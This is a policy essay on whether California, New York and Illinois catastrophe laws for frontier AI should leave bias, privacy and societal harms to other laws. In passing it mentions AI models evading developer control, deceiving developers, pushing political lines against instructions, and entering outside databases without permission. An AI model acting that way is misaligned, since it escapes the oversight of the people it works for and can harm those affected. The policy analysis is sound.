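# Whether frontier AI catastrophe laws should leave rights and societal harms to other laws

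## What do frontier catastrophe laws cover?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Between September 2025 and the summer of 2026, California, New York and Illinois enacted laws on the companies that build them. These "catastrophe laws" deal only with events that kill or seriously injure dozens of people, or destroy more than a billion dollars of property. None of them requires companies to test a model for racial bias, keep personal data out of its answers, or check whether it manipulates its users. Supporters of this design argue that other laws already deal with such harms. Critics reply that those laws often don't apply to the companies that train the models, so no law governs a large part of what the models do.

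It also matters which company a law reaches. The developer is the company that trains the model, for example OpenAI or Anthropic. The deployer is the company or agency that uses the model, or a product that contains it, on customers, workers or citizens. An employer that ranks job applicants with software running on a frontier model is a deployer. (The statutes use the verb differently. In all three, to "deploy" a frontier model means to make it available to a third party, which is something the developer does.)

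The harms outside the catastrophe laws fall roughly into two kinds. A rights harm injures a legally protected interest, such as equal treatment or privacy, and usually has identifiable victims. A societal harm damages shared conditions, such as public debate. It may be large in total even if the harm to each person is small or hard to prove.

Four older bodies of law are the usual candidates for handling rights and societal harms. Civil rights law forbids employers, lenders, landlords and others from treating people worse because of traits such as race, sex or disability. In some settings it also forbids practices that have unequal effects on groups defined by those traits, even without proof of intent ("disparate impact"). Privacy law limits how organisations collect, use and share personal information. Consumer protection law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Tort law lets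 an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury.

### California's definition, element by element

California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted on 29 September 2025. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any fine-tuning the developer adds later. Most of its duties depend on the defined term "catastrophic risk", and a risk must meet every element of the definition to count.

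A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material". Because the term covers possible harm as well as actual injuries, a developer has to start its assessments before any disaster has happened.

The developer must contribute materially to the harm by developing, storing, using or deploying the model, but the model need not be the only cause. The theft of badly guarded model weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) could therefore qualify, as could an accident while the developer was using the model in-house.

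The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. Property may be tangible or intangible, but a separate clause excludes lost equity value, so a scandal that cuts a company's market value by more than $1 billion does not count. The act does not define "serious injury", so a court would have to decide whether, for example, a grave psychiatric injury qualifies.

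The harm must arise from a single incident, another term without a definition. In that incident the frontier model must do at least one of these things:

- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
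- evade the control of its developer or user.

This list narrows the law at least as much as the casualty and dollar thresholds do. If a human hacker directs a frontier model step by step through an attack that causes $2 billion in damage, that is not a catastrophic risk on the plain wording, although most people would call the result a catastrophe. The model has not helped with a weapon on the list, the attack had meaningful human oversight, and the model did as its user told it.

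Finally, the statute excludes risks from three sources. The first is information that the model outputs, if it is publicly available in substantially similar form outside a foundation model (the statute's term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data). The second is lawful activity of the federal government. The third is harm from a frontier model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it.

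### How the drafts changed

The definition changed in the two months before the legislature finished with it. *SB 53* (2025), the July 2025 bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an earlier version. In that version, the harm was death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property", and it could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The behaviours, then listed under "dangerous capability", included assisting in a cyberattack as well as conducting one, and committing crimes with "limited" human intervention.

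Most of the later edits narrowed the bill. They deleted "scheme, or course of conduct", which matters for any harm that accumulates from many small events. They also shortened "rights in money or property" to "property". It is unclear how much this removed, because the final text still includes intangible property, but the old phrase would have covered purely financial losses more clearly. Other edits removed assistance to a human hacker and replaced "limited" human intervention with "no meaningful" oversight. Late edits also added the exclusions for public information, federal activity and equity value. Lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50, however, widened the definition.

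The same committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists other provisions that the legislature cut or narrowed before passing the bill. The legislature dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. It cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. It also replaced public disclosure of developers' risk assessments for models in internal use with confidential summaries for the state.

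The July draft did not cover bias, privacy or manipulation, so these cuts did not remove them from the bill. With "course of conduct" in the text, a claim over thousands of small financial losses would have come closer to the threshold. It would still have had to involve a dangerous capability from the list, which did not include discrimination, disclosure of personal data or persuasion.

### What developers have to do

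SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. According to AGORA's copy of the text, its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue together with their affiliates. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's capability thresholds, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

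A developer chooses its own thresholds and is then bound by them. The state does not set a safety standard that the framework must meet, and nothing in the act forbids releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk, so the law is limited even within the field it covers.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report summarizing its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

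All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reporting duty is somewhat wider than the main definition. It covers harm that has already resulted from a catastrophic risk, but also a single death or bodily injury resulting from loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights. Developers must also report when a model deceives them, outside a test, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

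Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company it can apply to. The penalty applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties under the act but face no civil penalty under this provision for ignoring them.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature originally passed it in 2025, was tougher and would have required more than disclosure. Developers would have had to implement "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disasters that would kill more than 100 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. The bill's penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat offences, according to the California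 committee's September analysis.

New York's governor and legislature then renegotiated the RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that they replaced much of its text with California's, including the test for which models the law covers. LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026) dates the amending act to 27 March 2026. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops the duty to implement safeguards, and its definition of catastrophic risk matches that of California's SB 53 in every element.

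The Illinois General Assembly followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which uses the same definition. It also has the same exclusions, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Unlike the earlier laws, it requires large developers to undergo an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

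| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident with a listed behaviour | Same | Same |
| Delayed start for developers' duties | None in the text | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
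| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Disclosure statement to operate in the state | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

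The audit requirement makes Illinois's law stricter but doesn't widen its scope. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's framework and transparency section, which deals with catastrophic risk. The act would not require an auditor who found evidence of biased outputs to include it in the report.

The shared definition reaches well beyond three states in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and argues that they amount to a de facto national standard, because frontier developers will operate in these states and nationwide. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Legislators elsewhere who use this template will probably adopt its definition of catastrophe too.

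### Three harms run through the definition

The three cases below illustrate the boundary. In each, a frontier model plays a real part in causing harm that could be very large.

Suppose that thousands of employers screen résumés with products that run on one frontier model, and that the model ranks equally qualified applicants lower when their names suggest that they are Black. The developer could foresee this, and the model contributes materially to it. The vendor's software does not exempt the developer, because that exclusion applies only where the model made no material contribution. A lawyer might try to reach $1 billion by adding up lost wages, but a job that an applicant never had is a doubtful kind of "property". The single-incident requirement is another obstacle, because thousands of employers rejecting people over many months hardly amount to one incident. Even if a court treated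 the model's release as the incident, the harm would not qualify, however many applicants were rejected, because hiring discrimination is not one of the listed behaviours, which are weapons assistance, cyberattacks, the named crimes and escape from control.

Leaks of personal data fall outside the definition for different reasons. Language models memorise some of their training text and can repeat it, so a model might give out private people's home addresses and medical details on request. If the same details are on a public web page in substantially similar form, the exclusion for publicly accessible information removes the risk from the definition. The exclusion's wording covers information of every kind, not only the chemistry facts for which it makes obvious sense. If the details came from a private source, such as users' earlier conversations, the exclusion does not apply. The leak still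 falls outside the definition, because exposure is neither bodily injury nor, on most readings, loss of property, and because it is not one of the listed behaviours. Nor is the leak a critical safety incident, since the clause on unauthorised access covers the model's weights, not the data of people in its training set.

A privacy case would come much closer to qualifying if a model with no human oversight broke into a hospital network and copied millions of records, because that would be a cyberattack and a single incident. But the patients' loss of privacy would not count towards the threshold, which is more than $1 billion in property loss or serious injury to more than 50 people.

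The last case is a purely societal harm, and the furthest of the three from anything in the statute. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users shifts their political opinions a few points towards one party. Persuasion is not on the list of behaviours, with one possible exception: a model that pushed a political line against its developer's instructions would arguably be evading its developer's control. The harm would still not meet the threshold, because changed votes are neither injuries nor property damage, however many there are. It also builds up over millions of conversations rather than arising from a single incident.

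California's legislators were told about all of these harms. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists bias, privacy risks and the manipulation of public opinion among the risks of frontier models, following the categories of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The analysis warns that chatbots can be more persuasive than humans, particularly when they have personal information about the user. It says bias and privacy violations have already had effects in the real world, and counts widespread social harm from malicious actors or from loss of control among the "more speculative" risks. The bill then attached its duties largely to the speculative group. Legislators chose that focus knowingly, and it may well be right for a catastrophe law.

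### What still touches these harms

A few provisions extend slightly beyond the definition of catastrophic risk. The most useful is the basic transparency report, which all three laws require every frontier developer to publish with a new model. Regardless of catastrophic risk, the developer must disclose the model's intended uses, any generally applicable restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. If its terms generally bar customers from using the model to make hiring decisions or run political campaigns, it must disclose that in the report. A regulator or rejected job applicant could then cite the published restriction in a case under another law, although the developer need not disclose how biased or persuasive the model is.

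The ban on false statements does little to extend the act to rights and societal harms. In the text in AGORA, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management of that risk, and a large frontier developer may not mislead the public about its compliance with its own framework. Neither prohibition covers a false claim that a model is free of racial bias. If a developer voluntarily added commitments on discrimination or manipulation to its framework, one could argue that the act binds it to them. But the act defines the framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a court could equally find that the additions are not part of it. The act also exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

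The whistleblower rules have similar limits. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. An engineer who reports that a model discriminates would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves intact and which covers reports of violations of law.

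The laws leave some room for expansion, which differs by state. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not to the definition of "catastrophic risk". The New York State Senate text is broader. It lets the state's new office consider further reporting or publication requirements that serve safety and transparency, within the act's purpose, and has the office recommend changes to the act in its annual report. The office could perhaps use the first power to ask for more information about non-catastrophic harms, but it is unclear whether that would survive a challenge, because the act's stated concern is catastrophic risk.

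All three statutes also contain a clause under which their duties add to those in any other law and do not limit existing rights or remedies. A developer therefore cannot defend itself against a discrimination or privacy claim by showing that it complied with SB 53. The statutes are less uniform on local rules. SB 53 bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules only if those rules concern frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk. The Illinois act goes further and makes the regulation of "artificial intelligence frontier models" an exclusive state power, without limiting this to catastrophic risk. Read literally, the act would stop Chicago from passing an ordinance on bias in frontier models, even though it imposes no duties on bias itself.

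## Why keep these laws narrow?

Defenders of narrow catastrophe laws usually argue that other laws will handle the rest, so the clauses that leave those other laws in force matter a great deal to them. Scott Wiener, the San Francisco state senator who wrote SB 53, told TechCrunch in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* (2025) that the act was "never intended to cover the field". He named algorithmic discrimination, job loss, deepfakes and scams as risks that other bills had tried to address.

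Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also wants those other bills. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law, he says people also worry about discrimination, lost jobs and chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). Some companies have also backed separate bills. Semafor's *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI* reports that Microsoft and Workday, which sells personnel software, endorsed a California bill on automated hiring and credit decisions while Wiener was promoting his own bill on the largest models.

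Others don't want such rules. Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, argued in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in 2024 that regulating AI by its uses could be "among the very worst ways" to do it. He objected in particular to new AI statutes built on disparate impact. He doesn't oppose all rules on harms outside the catastrophe laws, and had just published proposals on deepfakes. Someone with Ball's view can welcome a narrow frontier law because it omits rules they oppose. Wiener defends the omission as a division of labour, which works only if the other laws exist and are effective.

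The case for narrowness combines five claims, and a person can accept some of them without the others.

### Discrimination depends on how people use a model

Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends on the job, the pool of applicants, the employer's instructions and how much weight the employer gives the score. The employer knows these things and can check who gets hired, but the developer often can't. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, notes that developers may lack information about a model's downstream effects, especially when anyone can download the model (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). By contrast, a model that can explain how to grow a pathogen carries that ability into every product built on it, unless someone adds safeguards.

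On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, co-host and law professor Alan Rozenshtein makes a similar distinction. He finds it perfectly reasonable for a state to regulate how landlords and employers use AI, but he would rather leave frontier model development to Congress because it affects all Americans equally.

The line between model and use is less clear than this suggests. Weapons assistance also requires a user with very bad intentions, and bias can also come from the model itself. If one model ranks Black applicants lower in products used by thousands of employers, no single employer can retrain it. Bommasani and colleagues adopt the risk categories of the International AI Safety Report, which group bias with loss of control under "malfunctions", harms that arise when people without bad intent use a model as intended. Biological attacks are grouped with disinformation under malicious use.

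Defenders of narrow laws can make a better version of the argument, based on who is able and willing to prevent the harm. A terrorist won't carry out a risk assessment, so the law has to rely on the developer. An employer can be found, can pay damages and already has a duty to obey civil rights law. That is a good reason to put a duty on the employer, but not to exempt the developer, who may be the only party able to fix the model.

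Ball would not accept the employer's duty either, at least as states have proposed it. A draft Texas bill would have made companies assess AI for disparate impact in important decisions. Ball argued that under this bill, an electrician who used a language model to write bids would have to ask whether doing so could ever affect some group's access to electrical services.

### Discrimination is already illegal

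Civil rights and consumer law forbid discrimination and deception whatever tool a company uses, but before SB 53, managing catastrophic risk was largely voluntary. Wiener says in *Scaling Laws* that the heads of the major AI companies had promised safety testing to Congress, to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, and that he wanted to turn the promise into law. He also points to a smaller gap in ordinary whistleblower law, which didn't protect employees who reported dangerous but lawful projects.

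Bommasani and colleagues give this claim qualified support. They write that governments don't necessarily need AI-specific powers to deal with harms from AI. But they also recommend that agencies review their existing powers for gaps, so they leave open whether existing law is enough.

When Newsom's office published recommendations for new safety laws on 18 November 2026, it said that California already had laws on "nearly every major area of AI policy", according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Its list includes privacy, companion chatbots, deepfakes, fraud and workers. The list doesn't include discrimination or political manipulation by name, although the laws on workers may cover some discrimination.

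The comparison between the two kinds of harm is flawed because murder and sabotage were already illegal too, whatever tool the criminal used. The law didn't require developers to take precautions against them. A ban on discrimination by employers doesn't require developers to take precautions against bias either, so the law had the same gap for both kinds of harm.

Precautions matter more for catastrophes because remedies afterward can do so little. A court can order an employer to pay a rejected applicant, but it can't undo a mass poisoning, and a developer might not have the money to compensate the victims. This justifies regulating catastrophes first, but it is a less convincing reason to regulate only catastrophes, since many rejected applicants never learn that software played a part, and civil rights law may not apply to the developer even if they find out.

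### The two kinds of harm need different expertise

A developer needs biologists and carefully controlled tests to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. For example, Bommasani and colleagues cite a test on which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. That test doesn't measure how o3 would rank job applicants, which is a question for statisticians and employment lawyers with data on real hiring decisions.

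Regulators also specialise. It makes sense to report a chemical attack to California's Office of Emergency Services, but not biased lending. According to Wiener, it was hard to find even one willing agency. He complains in *Scaling Laws* that agencies resist new work and that interest groups fight over which agency should get it.

The evidence for the two kinds of harm also differed when California wrote the law. Like the Assembly committee, Bommasani and colleagues treated bias and privacy violations as established harms, and they called the evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control unclear but growing. A disclosure law makes the most sense for harms the government knows least about. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, describes the act as a way to collect evidence from the companies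 that have it, since regulating too early may entrench bad policy and waiting too long may leave people unprotected. On this view, well-documented harms such as bias need enforcement more than further reporting.

The same evidence could equally count against a law that covers only the less certain harms. The difference in evidence has also shrunk. In November 2026, Singer and colleagues wrote that once-hypothetical risks had become documented concerns, with models exploiting unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases without permission. This makes a catastrophe law look wiser, but it also gives lawmakers less reason to treat catastrophes as a special problem of missing evidence.

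The point about expertise is stronger, though it doesn't require separate statutes. A single act could send reports on weapons to one agency and reports on bias to another. Bommasani and colleagues want more transparency about how developers acquire training data and about models' downstream impacts, both of which SB 53 largely does not cover.

### A longer list means more paperwork

Ball makes this argument in the most detail, again about the Texas draft. The draft would have required developers to report on foreseeable discrimination, misuse of personal data and manipulation, and to redo the report whenever they substantially modified a model. Businesses that used AI for important decisions would have had to write an assessment of each use and update it twice a year. Ball predicted that they would file these assessments away and not use them.

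He also found a drafting problem that could recur if rights harms were added to a frontier law. The bill banned systems "capable of inferring" a person's emotions without consent. Any good language model can do that, so the bill would have accidentally outlawed GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models at the time. General-purpose models can do a little of almost everything, so it is risky to write rules about what they are capable of.

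A long list of harms can also hide the most serious cases. Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to start incident reporting with a tightly defined set of harms, because systems in other fields have collected so many reports that the important ones got lost. This is the best support in their report for a narrow law, but they also call for regular reviews and suggest letting agencies expand the criteria. California followed only part of this advice, since SB 53's annual review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

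Much of the burden Ball describes came from the number of businesses involved. By his estimate, the Texas draft would have covered developers of any size, as well as companies that used AI for high-stakes decisions and had annual revenue above very roughly $7.5 million. A frontier law covers only a few developers, and they could add bias testing to their frameworks without creating paperwork for businesses such as electricians.

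Narrow laws can produce useless paperwork too. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praises SB 53 but warns that its quarterly summaries of internal risk, which companies file even when nothing has changed, could become box-ticking. The paper calls the law narrow because it applies to few companies and favors disclosure over technical mandates. It doesn't discuss whether the law should cover discrimination. Useless paperwork therefore seems to depend more on how legislators write a duty, and on whether anyone reads the filings, than on how many harms the law lists.

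The remaining worry is that a safety team that has to study bias will have less time for bioweapons, unless the company hires more people. This seems plausible, but neither Ball nor the Reason Foundation offers evidence from companies that study both.

### Did a broad list of harms sink SB 1047?

The last claim is that narrow bills are politically easier to pass than broad ones. Supporters can point to Wiener's record, since his first frontier bill, SB 1047, failed in 2024 and SB 53 became law a year later.

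SB 1047 did have a broader definition. In the June 2024 version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed, a "critical harm" could be any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones;
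- the same level of harm from a model that autonomously did something that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it;
- "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

The last harm on SB 1047's list is a catch-all, but it probably wouldn't cover discrimination. A court would read it in light of the three before it, and a biased hiring tool doesn't threaten public safety the way a nerve agent does. Because the bill was already limited to catastrophes, we can't infer from its defeat how a bill that covered rights harms would have fared.

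But its duties were much heavier than SB 53's. Before training a model, developers would have had to build in a way to shut it down. Before releasing it, they would have had to adopt reasonable safeguards, and they could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. The attorney general could have sought up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. Since the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power alone, the maximum penalty for a first violation would usually have been above $10 million.

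The opposition concentrated on these duties and on who would bear them, and none of the objections described here concerned the list of harms. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill over its effect on innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, opponents worried that companies such as Meta would stop sharing their models to limit their liability. In the same article, Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, called the proposal "troubling" because it might concentrate the technology in a few large companies.

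The legislature passed an amended version anyway, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for his veto. The first was that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The second was that it did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He did not mention liability or an overlong list of harms. His second reason weighs against a narrow law, because many rights harms involve critical decisions and sensitive data.

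Zvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, says he doesn't accept "for a second" that Newsom thought the bill wasn't comprehensive enough. CBS News reported that Newsom had told a technology conference earlier in the month of the veto that the bill could have a "chilling effect on the industry". Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto simply to the industry's objections.

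The bill that Newsom did sign offers a way to test these explanations, because it shows which features he could accept a year later.

| Feature | SB 1047, June 2024 version | SB 53 as enacted | Did the veto message object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold based on computing power | Yes, plus a cost of over $100 million | Yes | Yes |
| Takes account of the setting of use | No | No | Objected that it did not |
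| Catch-all for other grave harms | Yes | No | No |
| Duty to prevent the harm | Yes | No, mainly disclosure | Only to "stringent standards" for basic functions |
| Penalty for a first violation | Up to 10 percent of development cost | Up to $1 million | No |

Newsom signed SB 53 even though both of his main objections apply to it as well. It still selects models by computing power and ignores the setting in which they are used. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that DeepSeek's latest models fall below the threshold, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. That is close to the danger from smaller models that Newsom had warned about.

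The duties and penalties changed far more. Wiener's explanation in *Scaling Laws* is that SB 1047 "was a liability law", that this "didn't fly", and that SB 53 is a transparency law instead. Comparing the two bills supports him. SB 53 also dropped the catch-all, so the texts alone can't rule it out as a factor, but nothing in the recorded opposition suggests that it mattered much.

### What the California Report recommended

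After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academics and policy experts, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group. Wiener says two of the three had opposed SB 1047. He introduced SB 53 with only the least controversial parts of the old bill, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster, and added the rest after the group reported.

A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office says that SB 53 enacts the group's recommendations. That is a fair description of its provisions on public disclosure, whistleblowers and incident reporting, but it would be an overstatement to apply it to the decision to leave out bias and privacy. Bommasani and colleagues take no position on any bill, and say they concentrated on frontier models because that was how they understood Newsom's request. They describe omitted topics, such as labour and the environment,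 as opportunities for further work.

Their chapter on scope discusses which companies and models a law should cover, but barely discusses which harms. They advise against basing thresholds on computing power alone. For laws aimed at large-scale harm from widespread adoption, they suggest thresholds based on a model's actual impact, citing models built into hiring or benefits decisions as an example. A legislature could use that advice to write a broader law than SB 53.

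### The record since 2025

The political claim has better evidence than SB 1047. MultiState (2025) counted a dozen AI safety bills across nine states in 2025, against 33 broad consumer protection bills similar to Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The consumer protection bills made little progress, and Colorado delayed its own law. The Illinois catastrophe law, by contrast, passed the state's House unanimously and its Senate almost unanimously in 2026. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, endorsed the Illinois law.

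These cases don't isolate the effect of which harms a bill covers. Bills like Colorado's put duties on the many businesses that use AI, so these bills have many more potential opponents than a law on a few developers. A fairer test would be an American frontier bill that added bias or privacy and kept everything else the same.

The count is also a problem for anyone who shares Wiener's view. If consumer protection bills keep failing, the separate statutes meant to handle the other harms won't exist. The count, which is the best evidence that narrow laws pass, would then also be evidence against leaving those harms to other laws. This isn't a problem for Ball, who didn't want those bills to pass.

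California's SB 53 covers a narrow set of harms, yet it doesn't impose strong duties. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market has no duty under the act to reduce it. Illinois's law is also narrow but requires annual audits, so a narrow law can at least be made stricter.

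A narrow law may be easier to defend in court. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, and Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold disclosure rules when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A developer could more easily challenge a duty to say whether its model manipulates voters than a duty to describe how it protects its model weights. But estimates of catastrophic risk are also open to dispute, so SB 53 is somewhat vulnerable too. In *Scaling Laws*, Wiener rejects such challenges, arguing that they would also threaten ordinary financial disclosures to investors.

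California's current plans would make its narrow law stricter but not much broader, although supporters could still hope that it will expand later. Random Lengths News reports that Newsom's November 2026 recommendations include mandatory safety standards, independent testing, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Singer and colleagues similarly call for better evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents and preparation for AI that automates its own research.

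## Why do critics say narrow laws leave a gap?

Critics of narrow catastrophe laws make three complaints, often in the same article. They say the laws leave out harms that are large but not lethal, that fear of catastrophe takes political attention that present harms need, and that AI companies back these laws because they are narrow. The complaints are independent, so each needs its own evidence.

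Eight California members of Congress ran two of them together in 2024, when they asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. According to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025), their letter called the bill "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks". It also complained that the bill largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that people could already demonstrate. Wiener dismissed the letter as "bad-faith whataboutism". He may have been right about the motives, but the complaint about scope could still be sound. As an argument, it has four premises:

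1. Some non-lethal harms of frontier models are large in total.
2. These harms come from choices that developers make in training.
3. Other laws don't reach those choices, or don't count harm that falls thinly on many people.
4. A duty in frontier law would reduce the harms.

The argument depends on all four claims. The first is partly a value judgement, because someone has to decide how many lost jobs or small deceptions matter as much as a death. The second is a question of fact, the third is a question of law and how it works in practice, and the fourth is a prediction.

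### Are the harms large?

In *From Principles to Policy* (2025), his testimony to a House committee for the consumer group Public Citizen, J.B. Branch says the harms of AI are "no longer speculative". He lists fraud, discrimination, workplace surveillance, sexual images of children and faked election material. On discrimination, he cites researchers at Lehigh University, who found racial bias in AI mortgage decisions, and at the University of Washington, who found that AI tools ranked job applicants differently depending on the race and gender their names suggested.

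Findings like these show that a model can discriminate, but not how many people have lost a loan or a job as a result. Measuring that would require audits of real decisions. If audits found that employers rarely act on biased rankings, the first premise would be false for hiring.

Some of the harms critics have in mind can't be measured by counting victims. In *Beyond the individual*, a paper on AI and European law, Nathalie Smuha (2021) distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm. If the police use a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour, a person who suffers discrimination because of it has suffered individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across the group. Societal harm goes beyond that sum, because everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

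Under Smuha's definitions, millions of small privacy losses are still a collective harm, whereas damage to democracy or the rule of law is a societal harm. Adding up individual losses could in principle measure the collective harm, but not the societal one.

Judging by *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), Noam Kolt would probably object to separating societal harms from catastrophes. His "black swans" are unpredictable, very damaging events that arise from the widespread adoption of unsafe AI. They include the manipulation of public information and severe damage to political institutions, as well as chemical weapons and failures of critical infrastructure. Kolt found three gaps in the American and European proposals of the time: general-purpose systems, the spread and misuse of AI, and "systemic risk" to institutions. SB 53 has since partly addressed general-purpose systems and their misuse,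 but damage to institutions doesn't count towards its thresholds.

Other critics worry about slow decline. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an essay from autumn 2026, gives the example of chatbots that answer questions about the news. Readers click through to the original articles far less often from chatbots than from search engines, which speeds up the decline of journalism. The essay uses the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's term "accumulative risk" for such gradual erosion, and suggests that people fail to act because they get used to it.

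The economist Dani Rodrik, in *To work for us, AI must not think for us*, fears that people will lose the ability, and the incentive, to think for themselves. He cites three MIT researchers' mathematical model of how this could end in catastrophe. The model shows that the result follows from certain assumptions, not that it is happening. Evan Liu (2026), in a student essay, *AI's Catastrophic Risk Isn't Rogue Machines, It's Cognitive Surrender*, argues that AI weakens the motive to learn by making knowledge less scarce. There is good evidence that students use AI a great deal, but the evidence that this use harms learning is much thinner. The New Republic's *Everybody’s Weirded Out by AI* reports a study in which 84 percent of high school students used it for tasks such as brainstorming, revising essays and research. The article also cites an MIT study that found less brain activity in students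 who wrote with AI, but this doesn't show that a generation has become worse at thinking.

The first premise is therefore fairly secure for fraud, plausible for discrimination, and still mostly a hypothesis for the decline of thought or public debate.

### Do they come from training?

A developer chooses a model's training text, the feedback that shapes its answers, and the languages in which to test its safeguards. Kolt traces biased outputs to patterns in internet text and in human raters' feedback. He also cites a study in which more powerful models were more likely to reinforce users' existing preferences without being asked to.

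Language is a less familiar example. According to Digital Trends' *AI has a safety problem nobody is ready for*, models may invent facts more often in languages with little training data, and their safeguards may be easier to get around. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A clinic that buys such a system can check its output but can't supply the missing training data.

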